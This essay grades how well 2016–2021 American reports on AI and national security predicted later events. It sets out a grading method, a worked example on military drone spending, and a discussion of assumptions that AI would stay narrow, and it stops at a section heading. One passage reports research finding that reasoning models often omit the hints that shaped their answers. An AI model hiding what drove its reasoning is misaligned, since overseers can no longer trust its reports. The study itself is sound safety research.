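# How well late-2010s national security reports predicted AI

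## The six sources and the state of AI when they were written

Between 2016 and 2021, American universities, think tanks and government bodies published several long reports on artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The reports were meant to tell generals, members of Congress and the public how AI would affect war, espionage, jobs and city life. All of them came out before November 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT gave most people their first close look at a large AI model, and many of their predictions can now be checked.

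The six sources come from Stanford University, Harvard's Belfer Center, the Congressional Research Service, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the RAND Corporation and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Three share the title *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so the institution's name is the safer way to tell them apart. The six differ a good deal in what their authors knew, whom they were writing for and how far ahead they were looking, and how much credit a prediction deserves depends on all three.

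### Who wrote the reports, and how

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) is the oldest of the six sources and is not mainly about security. It is the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a series that Stanford plans to continue for at least a century, with a new panel about every five years. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel of seventeen. Most members were AI researchers from universities and companies, and a few came from law, policy and economics. Their task was to picture a typical North American city in 2030 for the general public, governments, companies and other researchers.

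In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) described how the panel brainstormed online, drafted its sections in one full-day session in February 2016 and revised them over the following months. For each of eight areas of life, including transport, health care and entertainment, the members looked back fifteen years and then forward fifteen. They deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. This method is close to pure expert consensus and carries the usual risk of missing outcomes that the experts discounted. The committee that oversaw the project expected people to check the predictions, and hoped the report would be "useful for both its failures and successes in accurately predicting" where AI would go.

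Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (July 2017) for the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence services. They examined how governments had handled four earlier technologies that changed warfare (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) and drew five lessons and eleven recommendations. For example, an 1899 treaty against bombing from the air did nothing to stop air war in the First World War, so they inferred that nobody was likely to prevent the wider military use of AI either. The strength of such an argument depends on how closely AI resembles aircraft. Allen and Chan set no end date for their predictions.

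The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works for Congress, and its analysts brief members without taking sides. Hoadley and Lucas (2018), an Air Force officer on a fellowship and a CRS research manager, wrote the first version of its report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, dated 26 April 2018. They summarised what other people had written and, where analysts disagreed, reported the range of views. On how much AI would matter in combat, they reported that a small number of analysts expected minimal impact, while a larger number expected "at least an evolutionary if not revolutionary effect", a range so wide that it is hard to imagine an outcome outside it.

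The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also kept revising its report, with updates in January 2019, November 2019 (Sayler 2019), and on 10 November 2020 (Hoadley and Sayler). Some of the changes matter, so a CRS prediction needs the date of its version beside it. In April 2018 the summary listed intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, and autonomous vehicles as the fields of military AI research. By January 2019 the list also included "information operations", which covers propaganda and deception.

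Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for CSIS, a Washington think tank, with money from Thales USA, the American arm of a French defence company. The project's web page, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gives the release date as 5 November 2018 and describes the method, which was to hold working roundtables on topics such as investment, the obstacles to adopting AI and other countries' approaches. The report is about what the team called the "AI ecosystem", meaning the skilled staff, data handling, security, funding and policy that an organisation needs before AI is of much use to it. It is mostly diagnosis and advice. Its main prediction, which has no date, is that organisations that skip this groundwork will get little from AI.

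Two of the studies come from RAND, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to the American military. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether AI would stabilise or upset the balance between nuclear powers by 2040. Geist is a historian of Russia and Lohn is an electrical engineer. Their paper was part of a series on security in 2040. The second study, *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, introduced that series to policymakers and donors.

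Geist and Lohn relied on three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The first opened with four scenarios:

- the collapse of an arms treaty, followed by a Russian lead in nuclear weapons
- a Chinese arsenal as large as the American and Russian ones
- a successful use of small nuclear weapons by Pakistan against an Indian invasion
- a nuclear attack by a collapsing North Korean regime on its neighbours

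Participants then worked out which uses of AI states would want in each. The premise was that world politics is easier to predict than AI. The second workshop brought in AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories, and the third asked officials what they would do about the problems raised in the first two. Geist and Lohn recorded disagreement, whereas AI100 smoothed it out. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, but disagreed about how and why.

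The second RAND study was *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). Congress had ordered a study of AI in the Department of Defense, and in December 2018 the director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked RAND for an independent assessment. The team of 24, including Geist, drew on 102 interviews: 59 in the department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They added six historical case studies and a review of the department's spending on AI, which RAND did not make public. RAND released the report on 17 December 2019, according to the defence trade publication C4ISRNET (*The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI*, 2019).

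This source has the most usable timetable of them all. A later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), puts figures on it, counting from 2019. With steady investment from then on, AI for office systems such as hospital records would reach large-scale use within five years. Most tools that support missions, such as software that helps analysts go through drone video, would take five to ten years, and most AI in weapons would take more than ten. The team offered these figures as a rule of thumb and said that some projects could and should move faster.

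The sixth source is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created. Its fifteen members came from technology, business, universities and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was his deputy. The commissioners called their *Interim Report* of November 2019 an "initial assessment". Before publishing the *Final Report* in March 2021, they held public sessions, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and reached consensus on the text. They presented the final report as a strategy for "winning the AI era", which gave them a reason to dwell on what would go wrong if nobody acted. Its warnings should be read with that in mind.

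| Institution | Source | Date | Method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (panel of seventeen) | September 2016 | Expert consensus | 2030 |
| Harvard University | Belfer Center (Allen and Chan) | July 2017 | Historical analogy | None fixed |
| CRS | Hoadley and Lucas; later updates by Sayler | April 2018; updates in January 2019, November 2019 and November 2020 | Summary of existing literature | None fixed |
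| CSIS | Hunter and colleagues | November 2018 | Roundtables | None fixed |
| RAND | Geist and Lohn | 2018 | Three workshops, with scenarios | 2040 |
| RAND | Tarraf and colleagues | December 2019 | 102 interviews, six case studies | Up to 5, 5 to 10 and over 10 years from 2019 |
| NSCAI | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, interim | November 2019 | Commission's assessment | None fixed |
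| NSCAI | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, final | March 2021 | Commission's consensus | 2025 for its main defence goal |

Of these horizons, only RAND's five-year window and the commission's 2025 goal had passed by December 2026. *The Final Report* said the foundations for using AI widely across the Defense Department had to be in place by 2025, which was what the commissioners wanted rather than a forecast.

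The set has two further limits. First, AI100 makes predictions about cars, clinics, schools and jobs but none about weapons. The panel left out military uses because its brief was life in North American cities, though its overseers stressed that they did not mean to play down the dangers of AI in war. Second, the NSCAI's final report came out just after the decade in which the rest of the set began. In mid-2020 OpenAI, an American AI company, had released GPT-3, a model that could attempt many kinds of written task after seeing a few examples. The commissioners could take account of it, while Allen and Chan had nothing like it to look at in 2017, so a correct prediction about language models counts for less in the commission's final report than in any of the earlier reports.

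### What AI could do between 2016 and 2019

Early AI programs followed hand-written rules, so they could handle only problems simple enough to spell out in full. INFORMS's *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article for professional analysts about the CSIS study, described surges of optimism in the 1960s and 1970s and again in the 1980s. Each ended in an "AI winter", when disappointed sponsors stopped funding the research. People who wrote about AI for the Pentagon in 2018 knew this history, which gave them reason to be cautious.

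The new surge came from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without anyone writing the rules. In supervised learning, the most common form, engineers collect many examples with the right answers attached, such as a million labeled photographs. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute a label for a photograph, measures the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After millions of rounds, the program usually labels photographs correctly, even ones that were not among the examples. Deep learning is machine learning with a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of these adjustable numbers. In image systems, the early layers tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and the later layers to whole objects.

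Image recognition was the most prominent success. Programs in a yearly contest sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each picture. The deep network that won in 2012 missed about 15% of them, against about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner missed fewer than 4%, while a researcher who had practised on the test missed about 5%. The AI100 panel also credited deep learning with making speech understanding practical "on our phones and in our kitchens".

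In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind laboratory, made headlines by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The AI100 panel had drafted its sections the month before. AlphaGo relied partly on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and adjusts towards those that earn a reward, in this case winning. Tarraf and colleagues listed such results in games among the main advances of the period but added that their implications for the real world "remain unclear". Unlike war, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games.

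Generative adversarial networks are also relevant to much of what the authors expected. The technique trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fakes, such as a picture of a face, the other learns to tell fakes from real examples, and each round of training improves both. This was an early way to make convincing forged images. The technique also came up in a disagreement between two groups at RAND's second workshop. One group, mostly specialists in nuclear security, thought that AI could enable states to find and target an enemy's hidden missiles. The other group, which included a prominent expert on these networks, answered that most learning systems can be deceived, so a state could use the same methods to keep its launchers hidden.

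Language was the area of AI that was about to change greatly. A language model is a neural network that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. On 12 June 2017, three days after the last RAND workshop, researchers at Google posted the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, trained on about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs before it became incoherent. It could also make crude attempts at summarising and translating, although nobody had trained it for either. OpenAI held back the full version until November of that year because it feared misuse.

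RAND conducted its government interviews for the Pentagon study from April to August 2019, when GPT-2 was already in the news. In their summary, Tarraf and colleagues highlighted advances in classification and prediction for images, text and speech, and in games, but not in text generation. This was an ordinary judgement at the time, because GPT-2 was a curiosity with no obvious use.

The AI these reports describe was narrow, meaning that each system did one task or a small family of tasks. Hunter and colleagues called AI "highly problem-specific and context-dependent". Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, found it impressive "but specialized". The AI100 panel wrote that every application took years of research and "a careful, unique construction". Grosz and Stone explained that driving a car and folding laundry seem related because one person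 can do both, but they need very different algorithms. A single AI capability that would make any device more intelligent, they wrote, "remains science fiction". These descriptions were accurate for 2016 and even for 2018, but the panel was looking ahead to 2030.

Reliability was the other common worry. Many people saw IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as the leading example of AI, but researchers who worked with it told INFORMS that people had to prepare a great deal of data before it was useful. David Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, compared the output of deep networks to hunches. He pointed out that an army cannot fire a hundred million artillery shells to check that they fail less than once in ten million shots. It needs a theory of which conditions strain the shell most, and no such theory existed for AI. Tarraf and colleagues similarly concluded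 that testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe, especially in systems where a failure could kill.

The six sources did not share a definition of AI. The 2019 defence act contained as many as five, and the RAND team, having found no consensus in dozens of interviews, chose not to define AI at all. One definition listed by Hoadley and Sayler covers any artificial system that can act in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", which might include many older autopilots. The NSCAI went wider still and treated AI as a stack that includes talent, data and hardware as well as algorithms. Under that definition, a shortage of engineers or computer chips is a fact about AI. The AI100 panel defined AI as a science and a set of computing technologies, which would make the same shortage a fact about the labour market or the chip industry.

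## Turning report prose into claims that can be graded

Terms other than "AI" also need defining. A forecast about "military robots" or "large-scale use" can be graded only after someone decides what those terms cover, and the six sources often left that open. They are also written in ordinary paragraphs, where one sentence can combine a fact about the present, a piece of advice and a prediction. A grader therefore needs a procedure for extracting the predictions, and has to apply it the same way whether a source looks wise or foolish in 2026.

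### From a sentence to a grade

The grader first looks for sentences about the future that some event could prove wrong. Many sentences don't qualify. For example, Hoadley and Lucas wrote that AI has the potential to become part of virtually everything, but no event could show that it lacked that potential.

Next the grader copies the report's exact words, because even small ones can affect the grade. Hoadley and Lucas also reported that some studies expected yearly AI investment to grow to "as high as $126 billion by 2025". An outcome of $60 billion would arguably still fit "as high as". If one sentence contains two predictions, the grader splits it into two claims.

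The third step is to identify whose forecast it is. The $126 billion is a borrowed forecast, taken from other people's studies. It gets a grade like any other claim, but most of the credit or blame belongs to the people who made it. Those who repeated it are still responsible for choosing it, which matters because a member of Congress who read the number in a CRS report had little reason to look further.

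Then the claim needs a due date. The grader uses the authors' date if they gave one, or else the horizon for the whole study, such as 2030 for AI100. If there is neither, the grader checks the claim at the cut-off date of 5 December 2026. If the event has happened, the claim held. If it has not, the claim is not yet due, unless the authors wrote something like "soon" or "in the near term", which the grader reads as five years. This rule favours vague authors, because an undated prediction that something will happen can come true at any time and almost never fails. Any comparison between institutions has to allow for this.

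Grading dated predictions before their deadline is biased against sceptics. If someone predicted in 2016 that something would happen by 2030, a grader in 2026 may be able to confirm the prediction but cannot yet refute it. The reverse is true of a prediction that it would not happen by 2030. Tarraf and colleagues made a cautious prediction of this kind when they estimated that most AI in weapons was more than ten years away from 2019. Events could refute their estimate at any time, but nobody can confirm it before the end of 2029.

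The grader uses the measure closest to the report's wording and prefers official records and published tests to press coverage. A budget request or purchase plan shows what somebody intended, so it cannot settle a claim about what happened. Events after a claim's due date do not count.

| Grade | When a claim gets it |
|---|---|
| Held | What the authors described had happened by the due date |
| Partly held | Part of it happened, or it happened on one reasonable measure and not on another |
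| Failed | The due date passed without it, or events ruled it out earlier |
| Not yet due | The due date falls after 5 December 2026 and events have not settled the matter |
| Not checkable | No public evidence could settle it, or nothing could count against it |

Forecasts of sums of money and other quantities need some tolerance. A forecast held if the outcome was within about 20% of the predicted amount, partly held if the outcome was further off but within a factor of two, and failed otherwise. These thresholds are arbitrary, and readers can apply others to the same evidence.

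Some sentences look like predictions but aren't. The simplest case is a goal, such as the NSCAI's 2025 target for the Pentagon. People who write that something must be ready by 2025 may well expect that it won't be, which could be why they wrote it. A goal gets no grade, since whether the Pentagon met it reflects the Pentagon's performance rather than the commissioners' foresight.

Scenarios are harder to grade. Allen and Chan described several possible futures and added that these were "not meant as firm predictions". A scenario presented this way cannot be checked as a forecast, even if something very like it happened later. If the authors state elsewhere, in their own voice, that the technology behind the scenario will arrive, that statement is a separate claim and gets its own grade. This rule may be too lenient, because authors choose which futures to describe and readers remember the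 vivid ones. A set of scenarios that all miss the main development of a period is evidence against the method that produced them, so how closely they matched events is worth recording, but it does not belong in the count of right and wrong predictions.

Conditional warnings predict what will happen unless somebody acts, so the grader first checks whether anybody did. If policy stayed roughly the same, the grader grades the warning as usual. If the government did most of what the authors asked for, the claim can't be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

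### A worked example: military robots

In their report, Allen and Chan repeated a forecast that world spending on military robots, by which they meant unmanned vehicles, would reach $16.5 billion by 2025. The forecast looks easy to check because it has an amount, a date and a subject.

The forecast came from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Allen and Chan cited Sander and Wolfgang, who expected in *The Rise of Robotics* that spending on robots of all kinds would reach about $67 billion. BCG's press release, *Rise of the Machines* (2014), gives the breakdown. Military spending on robots would grow by 8.1% a year from 2010, which implies a starting point of about $5.1 billion. BCG's military category covered unmanned aerial, ground and underwater vehicles "among other applications". Tobe (2014), in *Latest research report shows 10.4% CAGR for robotics to 2025*, included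 exoskeletons, the powered frames that a soldier would wear, so BCG was counting more things than Allen and Chan were.

The forecast was also nearly three years old when the Belfer report came out in July 2017. A month earlier, BCG's *Global Spending on Robots Projected to Hit $87 Billion by 2025* (2017) had raised the total for all robots to $87 billion. Wolfgang, Lukic and colleagues attributed the sharp increase to consumer demand, so the forecast for military robots may have hardly changed.

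The 2025 outcome depends on what one counts. The closest single measure comes from the Teal Group, an aerospace market research firm. Zaloga (2024), in *Military UAS Sector Study Released*, put world spending on developing and buying military drones at about $14.9 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, 10% below the forecast. His figure leaves out ground and sea vehicles, running costs and secret programmes. He also classes "kamikaze" drones, which blow up on their targets, as missiles.

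Spending on new drones alone was much lower. According to Shephard's *2025 UAV market review*, buyers worldwide spent $7.8 billion on them that year, less than half of the forecast. Shephard's *Defence Insight Briefs* had estimated $8.2 billion beforehand.

Zaloga's total leaves out secret programmes and vehicles that do not fly, and adding them would raise it. His estimates of the American market share with and without secret programmes imply that these would add about a fifth to world purchases and about half to research spending over the coming decade. For vehicles that do not fly, DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* lists $210 million for ground vehicles, $1.7 billion for surface vessels and $734 million for underwater ones in the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request. The whole request, $13.4 billion, covered so many kinds of project that Sherman (2025),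 in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, had to trace it through 348 separate entries. Someone could reasonably leave out a few dozen of them and get a different total.

The largest gap is the war in Ukraine, which relies heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small exploding drones that a pilot steers through a video link. In early 2025 the Ukrainian government planned to buy 4.5 million of them for more than 110 billion hryvnias, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Purchase 4.5 Million FPV Drones In 2025*. The defence ministry gave the value as more than $2.6 billion in a statement carried by the Grenada Chronicle. The army was on course to receive only about three million by the end of the year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Yet spending on drones of all kinds went well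 past the plan. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) gives 333.6 billion hryvnias for the first half of 2026, twice the amount for the same months of 2025. That implies about 167 billion hryvnias, or roughly $4 billion, in the first half of 2025. Zaloga may have already counted some of these drones, but Russia's purchases would add to the total.

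| What counts as spending on military robots | Amount in 2025 | Grade on that definition |
|---|---|---|
| New drones only (Shephard) | $7.8 billion | Failed |
| Development and purchase of drones, without secret programmes or exploding drones (Zaloga) | $14.9 billion | Held |
| The same, plus half a year of Ukrainian drone contracts | About $19 billion | Held |
| All unmanned vehicles, including secret, ground, sea and exploding ones | Probably well over $20 billion | Partly held (too low) |

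The forecast partly held. Allen and Chan wrote about unmanned vehicles in general, and their wording doesn't exclude vehicles that explode, so the widest count fits best, and by that count the forecast was too low. A reader who agrees with Zaloga that an exploding drone is ammunition would say that the forecast held. Either way, BCG deserves most of the credit for getting the rough size right, though it may have been partly lucky. It projected steady growth across the market, while Zaloga describes American purchases declining after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and growth moving to other countries.

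Two other figures do not belong in the comparison. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", but this was only a request, made after the due date, and it also covers logistics. A later report from the Belfer Center itself puts world military spending on AI at $9.2 billion in 2023, but much military AI is software with no vehicle attached, and many drones contain little AI.

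### What "likely" means

BCG gave a number, but the six sources far more often use words like "likely" or "could", and readers disagree about what those words mean.

In 1951 Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had joined the CIA's Office of National Estimates and later directed it, discovered that people can take the same phrase to mean very different odds. That March his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia during the year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the man, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

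In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recounted that he and a colleague drew up a short chart that tied phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. They gave no odds for words such as "possible", "could", "may" and "might". Kent wanted analysts to keep these words for important events whose chances they could not estimate, and not to strengthen them with an adjective, as his office had done with "serious".

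Many of Kent's colleagues resisted. According to *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on his career, one complained that odds would make the CIA sound like a betting shop, and Kent answered that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet". The chart never became a standard part of the estimates. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, which a later CIA article calls an "experiment".

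The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, set official probability ranges for words such as "likely" in *Analytic Standards* (2015). "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. The directive also requires analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. But it applies only to the intelligence agencies, and the professors on the AI100 panel never agreed to use "likely" in that way. Reading "likely" as 70% is a convention, chosen because 70% falls within both Kent's range for "probable" and the ODNI's range for "likely".

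Once a claim has a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was. The formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the author gave to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Giving every claim 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 did worse than someone with no information.

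Suppose an author called three things likely, read here as 70%, and two of them happened. Each of those two contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the third contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The Brier score is the average, (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49)/3 = 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Reading "likely" as 55% or 80% would change little, since both give about 0.24. Different outcomes would change the score far more, to 0.09 if all three things had happened or 0.36 if only one had, so a Brier score based on so few claims mostly measures luck.

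Few claims in the six sources allow even this much. "Could" and "may" give no odds, by either Kent's reading or the ODNI's. Where a source uses "will", it is rarely clear whether the writer meant 99% or was only writing firmly. Many sentences that do have a usable probability word have no date. Forecasts can be more precise than this. IARPA, whose director received Allen and Chan's report, sponsored a multi-year forecasting tournament in which people put numerical probabilities on geopolitical questions. *Beacon and Warning* reports that the best forecasters gave the most finely graded probabilities. Numerical forecasts can still be wrong, and Kent's own office was often wrong despite his care about wording.

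### How grading can go wrong

Researchers have scored other sets of AI forecasts, but a useful precedent for grading think-tank prose is Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who began his career at RAND, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, and Muehlhauser examined how those forecasts had turned out.

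Muehlhauser relied on an earlier assessment by Richard Albright, who in 2002 asked eight experts from science and industry to judge each forecast independently on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (1) to "What were they thinking?" (5). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. Kahn and Wiener had written that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, so on a plain reading they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser considered a more charitable reading, that they gave each item only a good chance, perhaps 65–90%. He rejected it because the book also lists "less likely" items, on which they would accept even bets "give or take a factor of five". That range includes odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they must have given the items on the main list a higher probability.

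Albright graded every item on a ready-made list. The six AI sources contain no numbered list of forecasts, so the grader has to choose claims, and it is natural to choose the memorable ones. Kahn and Wiener expected "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but they also expected people to hibernate for months or years. Quoting only the computers or only the hibernation would give a misleading picture of their accuracy. A grader can avoid this by including dull claims as well as striking ones and choosing them for their wording before considering how they turned out.

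Albright also had eight judges, who disagreed a good deal. Muehlhauser noticed that they agreed most on clear forecasts, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". A single grader cannot reveal such disagreement, so each grade has to come with the original wording, the evidence and the best case for a different grade.

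In 2026 everyone knows about chatbots and drones in Ukraine, and a vague sentence from 2017 can easily seem to describe them. Graders cannot forget these things, so their main protection against hindsight is to ask what an ordinary reader would have taken the sentence to mean in the year it appeared, and what outcome would have counted against it.

Easy predictions can be correct without being informative. Kahn and Wiener remarked that, without strong signs to the contrary, the best single forecast for tomorrow's weather is more of today's. Similarly, a person who always predicts that armies will buy new equipment slowly, or that great powers will not sign a treaty, will usually be right but tell readers nothing new. Muehlhauser pointed out that he could not tell how good a 45% success rate was because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items. Most of the AI reports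 lack such a comparison too. A partial substitute is to check whether informed people disagreed at the time, since a correct claim deserves more credit if they did. A simple tally of grades ignores this difference, so it will always favor cautious authors to some degree.

The last problem is that a warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that the most important reason to study the future was to see how it depends on today's choices, so that people could change it. Suppose a commission warns that the United States will lose its lead in some technology within five years, Congress spends heavily in response, and the lead survives. The forecast did not come true, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the spending. It's also possible that the lead would have survived anyway, and the outcome looks the same in both cases.

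A grader can sometimes tell a disaster that was prevented from a false alarm by looking at what people did and when. If there is a record of a government acting on the danger early enough, and on a large enough scale, to have changed the result, the warning counts as not checkable. The case for prevention is stronger if events were visibly heading toward the predicted harm before the government stepped in. Without such a record, the warning counts as failed, because otherwise anyone who raised a false alarm could claim to have prevented the disaster.

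## Predictions about how general and capable AI would become

Almost all national security reports from the late 2010s predicted that each use of AI would need its own system, and many of their other predictions followed from that. How quickly AI spreads depends a good deal on whether separate systems are needed. If they are, AI reaches hospitals, offices and armies one expensive project at a time, whereas an improvement to a single system that can do many jobs reaches all of them at once.

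### The assumption that AI would stay narrow

In the summary of its 2016 report on life up to 2030, the AI100 panel assumed that "each application typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction." It also predicted substantial growth in "similarly targeted applications", so it expected AI to grow as a collection of separate tools.

The panel's forecast that new AI applications would typically need years of dedicated engineering failed. In 2026, a firm that wants software to sort complaints, translate contracts or write small programs usually starts with a general-purpose model that another company has already trained, and describes the job in ordinary words. Someone could still argue for "partly held", because the panel's own examples were self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and physical help for elderly people, and driving at least did take years of dedicated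 engineering.

In their 2018 CRS report, Hoadley and Lucas likewise classed every existing AI system as narrow. They also warned that systems were brittle and could fail in conditions they were not trained for. They gave the example of a program that had learned mainly from formal text, such as Wikipedia articles, and could not interpret informal posts on Twitter. They wrote that the best-performing algorithms were "currently unable to explain their processes".

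These statements describe AI as it was then, so they get no grade, but some are now out of date. Language models now handle slang easily, and the leading ones are not narrow. The remark about explanations still largely applies. A model in 2026 can write out its reasoning but may leave out what decided the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When the models used the hints, one mentioned them only 25% of the time and another 39%.

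### How one model came to do many jobs

Supervised learning, the usual method in 2016, required a new set of labelled data for each new task. Language models need no labels because the correct answer, the next word, is already in the text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and training raises the probability of the word that actually follows. Engineers can therefore train a language model on as much text as they can collect.

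Guessing the next word well takes many skills. If an English sentence comes just before its French version, a model that can translate will guess the French words better. If a page ends with the total of a bill, a model that can add will guess the total better. Nobody has to list these skills in advance or design a system for each one.

The transformer, introduced in June 2017, made it practical to train language networks on a huge scale. Earlier networks processed a passage one word at a time, so extra chips did little to speed up training. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, so engineers can spread the work over thousands of chips. Allen and Chan's Belfer Center report came out a month later, when hardly anyone outside the field had reason to notice the transformer.

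OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could give it a task by typing a paragraph with a few examples, where the same task had previously needed a data set and a research team, though its results were uneven. OpenAI then had people write example answers and rank the system's attempts, and trained its models to produce the kinds of answers people preferred. It released ChatGPT, which was built this way, on 30 November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023.

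The agents of 2025 and 2026 came from two further changes. Developers trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs that must pass a set of tests. They also gave the models tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code. An agent takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step until the job is done. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) described how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

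The 2016 panel knew about most of the ingredients of later language models. Its list of active research areas begins with learning from very large data sets and deep learning, and mentions "significant inroads" into language. But the panel treated language processing as a branch of machine perception, like vision, so it expected progress to bring better transcription, translation and dialogue. It attributed slow progress in robotics largely to the difficulty of getting large labelled data sets. People who extrapolated from one-task systems assumed that this difficulty would remain. Training on raw text removed most of it for language, which nobody could have predicted by counting earlier projects.

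A second panel, chaired by Michael Littman, wrote AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) and added notes to the 2016 text. Julie Shah, who served on both panels, led the work on the notes. The second panel wrote that the inroads into language mentioned in 2016 had become "some of the most dramatic advances in AI", and named GPT-3. In the printed notes, it did not comment on the sentence about "unique construction" or connect it to these advances. It wrote that the 2016 statement that no general-purpose AI existed was still true.

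### Why computing power and investment were better guides

Allen and Chan expected "rapid progress for at least another decade" but did not try to work out what future AI systems would look like. They based their forecast on the combination of four things that had been driving progress: faster computing, larger data sets, better machine learning methods and rising commercial investment.

Such a forecast can be right even if its authors have no idea which design will win. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) later explained part of the reason in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and found a regular relation between computing power and error:

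L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the amount of computing used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on many tasks at once. But each increase costs roughly ten times as much as the last unless chips get cheaper, so further gains depend on continued investment, which is why investment belonged on Allen and Chan's list.

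Investors kept putting money into AI. Nvidia, whose chips companies use to train most large models, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in American share prices in 2025, according to Constantin (2026) in the *Stanford AI100 report*.

The claim held, although the decade it covers does not end until July 2027. Only an extraordinary halt in the remaining seven months would make the ten years look slow, and 2026 has been the fastest year so far. The claim was vague, since "rapid" has no agreed meaning, but it was not a safe bet. The field had been through two AI winters, and four years after the forecast a panel of specialists doubted that deep learning would remain the dominant approach.

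Allen and Chan also regarded hardware as the most vulnerable of the four drivers. This was reasonable in 2017, when chip makers were finding it harder to keep shrinking the parts of a chip. Companies got around the problem by designing chips specially for neural networks and buying enormous numbers of them. None of the four drivers has stalled, so nobody can tell which would have done so first. The claim could be defended on the grounds that advanced chips became scarce and governments fought over them, but investment could also be seen as the weaker driver. Constantin reported that the third AI100 panel found in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way".

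### Whether older methods would return

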